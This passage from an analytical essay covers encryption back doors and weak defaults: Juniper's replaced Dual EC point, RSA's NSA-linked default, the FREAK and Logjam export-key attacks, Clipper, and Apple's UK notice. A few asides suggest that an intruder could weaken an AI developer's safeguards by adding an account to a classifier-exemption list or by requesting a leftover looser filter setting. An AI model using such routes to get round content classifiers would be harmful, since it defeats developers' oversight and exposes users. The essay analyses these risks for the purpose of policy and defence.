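An intruder able to edit Juniper's source code could have weakened the product without Dual EC. Juniper also found an unauthorised master password in ScreenOS. Bloomberg dates its insertion to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues traced it to a release from April 2013, which is a reason not to rely on Bloomberg's sources for every detail. But building a way to decrypt traffic into a product that lacks one generally requires large changes, which others may notice. In ScreenOS, the intruders only had to replace a few numbers. If an AI developer keeps a list of accounts that its classifiers ignore, an intruder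 might likewise only need to add a line to it.

Days after Juniper announced the breach, ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) collected comments from security specialists still guessing at what had happened. One argued that if the NSA was not responsible, someone else had built on an American back door. Later evidence mostly supports this, but nobody has established that Juniper's original Q was a working back door for the NSA. Juniper's other customers were exposed either way, because the generator let whoever controlled Q read their traffic.

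### A default at RSA

RSA Security sold BSafe, a toolkit of encryption functions that other companies built into their products. Citing two sources familiar with the contract, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA had received $10 million in a deal with the NSA that made Dual EC the toolkit's default random number generator. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year.

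RSA denied entering a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator. The blog post *NSA Spying* quotes RSA's explanation that it had made Dual EC the default in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in efforts to strengthen encryption. This denial does not rule out that RSA took a payment while believing the generator was sound. Several of the current and former employees Menn interviewed said government officials had misled RSA, although most of those interviewed thought the company had been wrong to agree.

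Even if RSA acted in good faith in 2004, that would not explain why it kept Dual EC as the default for six years after the Microsoft researchers' warning. RSA stopped shipping it as the default only after NIST's reversal in September 2013, according to a blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Until then, companies that built BSafe into their products, and those companies' customers, got Dual EC unless a programmer changed the setting.

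Bernstein and colleagues describe tests of how much this mattered for secure web connections. They and other researchers replaced Q in several encryption libraries with a point for which they knew d, then attacked the connections using a cluster of 16 processors. The attack took less than three seconds at worst against one version of BSafe, and about an hour against another.

Microsoft and Cisco also included Dual EC in software but made other generators the default. OpenSSL, a free encryption library used by millions of websites, added it at the request of a sponsor it did not name. A bug made OpenSSL fail its self-test whenever someone selected Dual EC, and nobody seems to have complained, so probably nobody was using it. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) notes that Dual EC appears to have been used only rarely.

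George's prediction was therefore roughly right where customers had to choose the generator themselves, but wrong at RSA and Juniper, where the supplier had chosen it for them. Similarly, AI customers must apply for some exceptions, such as Microsoft's option to turn off content filters, while a change to the developer's defaults applies to them without a request.

### Short keys for export

In the 1990s the US government required companies to weaken the encryption in products they shipped abroad. For RSA, a common encryption method, this meant 512-bit keys. The security of an RSA key depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its two prime factors. Researchers first publicly did this for a 512-bit number in 1999. By 2015 anyone could do it in three or four hours on rented computers for $75, according to lecture slides from UC San Diego.

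Web servers that dealt with foreign customers needed to support the short keys as well as ordinary ones. Many still supported them in 2015, long after the United States had relaxed the rules. In March of that year researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary strong encryption.
2. An attacker between them changes the request to one for export encryption.
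3. The server sends a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it did not ask for one.
5. The attacker, who has already factored that key, can read the connection and impersonate the site.

The security firm Feisty Duck explains that servers were supposed to replace these keys often, but some kept the same one for a very long time. An attacker could factor such a key once and use it against many visitors. The affected browsers included some that relied on encryption software from Apple, Microsoft or OpenSSL, so Americans using ordinary American software could receive the weak encryption once meant for foreigners.

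Estimates of how many sites accepted the short keys depend on which sites researchers counted. DigiCert (2015), which sells security certificates for websites, reported that 36.7% of sites with browser-trusted certificates and 9.5% of the million most popular sites accepted them as of 6 March. Among all secure web servers, the share fell from about 26% on 3 March to less than 10% a week later, according to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*. The later figure came from researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, who scanned the whole internet in eight hours and also found that many servers shared the same weak keys.

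The rapid fall suggests that most operators had no use for the short keys and had just never removed them. They had little reason to, because switching off an old option takes some effort, might cut off an old customer and brings no visible benefit. The option also looked harmless, because modern browsers no longer asked for export encryption. FREAK worked because two assumptions were wrong. Server operators could assume that browsers would never request a short key, and browser makers could assume that servers would never send one unasked.

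A related export option remained available after FREAK was publicized. Later in 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described the Logjam attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. The export version used 512-bit prime numbers. As in FREAK, an attacker changed the browser's request, but the fault lay in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, not in particular browsers. The server signed the weak numbers it sent but not the name of the option it was using, so the browser could not tell that someone had changed its request.

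*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* reports that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime instead of generating their own. After a week of calculation for that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute each. The shared prime exposed 7% of the million most popular sites that used encryption. In response, the makers of the main browsers began changing them to reject short primes.

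The export rules weakened encryption for a whole market, whereas Juniper had a single favoured buyer. The rules still show how a weak option can outlast the customers who needed it. An AI developer could create the same problem by leaving a looser filter setting in its software after the contract that required it ended. An attacker could then find a way to request that setting even if nobody was using it.

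Some designers apparently made one weak version for everyone instead of two separate versions. The UC San Diego slides give the example of GEA-1, a cipher designed in 1998 to protect data on 2G mobile phones. Its designers had to make it "generally exportable". In 2021 researchers found an attack that needed only about 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly a trillion, and suspected that the designers had deliberately limited the cipher's strength to 40 bits to comply with European export rules. If so, domestic customers got export-grade protection even when no attacker interfered.

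### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the NSA introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and other communications while letting the government decrypt them. A device with the chip encrypted each conversation with a new key, then sent a copy of that key encrypted under another key known to the US government. An investigator with legal authority could decrypt the copy of the key and listen. The NSA calls such a design NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", because it is supposed to be secure against everyone else.

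The government bought equipment with the chip for its own agencies, and might have expected its orders to create a market. Private demand never followed, and the plan to put the chip into American telecommunications equipment failed. RSA, which later made Dual EC its default, was a leader in blocking the plan, according to Menn.

Clipper and Dual EC had similar designs in one respect. Checkoway and colleagues point out that Q works like a public key for encrypting information and d like the government's private key for decrypting it. But it was public knowledge that Clipper gave the government a key, so buyers could refuse it and competitors could campaign against it. Customers also had to acquire a physical chip. Juniper's customers got Dual EC in a software update, and the company had told them its use was safe. Publicity and the need for a separate chip seem to have limited Clipper's spread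 more than any technical feature did.

Openness does not always stop weak encryption from spreading. The export rules were public, but companies followed them because they were compulsory. Private buyers could decline Clipper, and they can also decline most versions of AI models that developers make for governments.

### Apple and the United Kingdom

Apple's dispute with the United Kingdom began with a government demand that The Washington Post reported in early 2025. According to the newspaper, the Home office, the British interior ministry, had given Apple a "technical capability notice". The law lecturers Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help when investigators obtain a warrant. This can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance,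 and the company may not reveal it without the government's permission.

The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage service. Under iCloud's standard protection, Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and photos and can decrypt them in response to a lawful request. Under the advanced setting, only the customer's own devices hold the keys to most of the data. The first notice reportedly demanded access to such data worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users in February 2025 and challenged the demand before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases.

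American officials objected, and on 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, wrote that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued another order in September. The new order applied only to British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

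The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security. They stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They did not publish the notice's content or decide whether it was lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

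*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November, Apple still offered Advanced Data Protection everywhere outside the UK. British customers who had already turned it on could keep it for now, but Apple had told them they would eventually have to turn it off to keep using iCloud. So far, the British demand has visibly weakened protection only in Britain. Users in Brazil or France seem to have benefited from American pressure on the British government, which had reportedly wanted access to their data too.

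Apple could limit the effect to one country because it withdrew a feature rather than building a secret way around it. British customers now get the standard protection that is the default elsewhere, and can know that Apple holds the keys. In September 2025 Apple wrote that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any of its products. Outsiders cannot fully check this while the notice is secret, but it is consistent with Apple's public actions.

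Even this arrangement affects some people abroad. A British user's backup may contain messages or photos from an American friend, and Apple can decrypt those copies even if the friend uses iCloud's stronger encryption setting. The friend may not know that the British user lacks that setting.

The government argues that it wants nothing new. A spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson also said that strict safeguards apply and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data. The argument is fairly strong for accounts with standard protection, because Apple already holds the keys to those accounts everywhere, but it is weaker for accounts with the advanced setting, because Apple would have to obtain keys that the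 setting was designed to keep from it.

If Apple kept the advanced setting but secretly gained access to British accounts, it might build the necessary mechanism into software it distributes worldwide. Vodafone Greece similarly received a tapping function it had not asked for. A check on the account's country could keep the mechanism inactive elsewhere, but an intruder or another government could still target it. Checkoway and colleagues argue from the Juniper case that anyone proposing such a system should have to prove that nobody could subvert it in the same way.

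Careful engineering would lower the risk to Apple's other customers but not remove it. Apple could presumably design and test a mechanism more carefully than Juniper did, store its keys in protected hardware and record every use. Juniper may not be a fair guide to Apple, because it used a generator that experts had warned against and its main precaution never ran. But Juniper believed its precautions worked, and for three years it did not notice that someone had replaced Q.

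Other governments could also cite British access when demanding their own, as they cited BlackBerry's reported deals. Apple has avoided creating that precedent by withdrawing the setting, although another government could still demand that Apple withdraw it in that government's country.

The secrecy has made this harder for other countries to judge. US Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss further details with Congress. At the full hearing, the tribunal will consider whether British law lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. It accepted in November that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security, so it may hear in private much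 of the evidence on what Apple must build.
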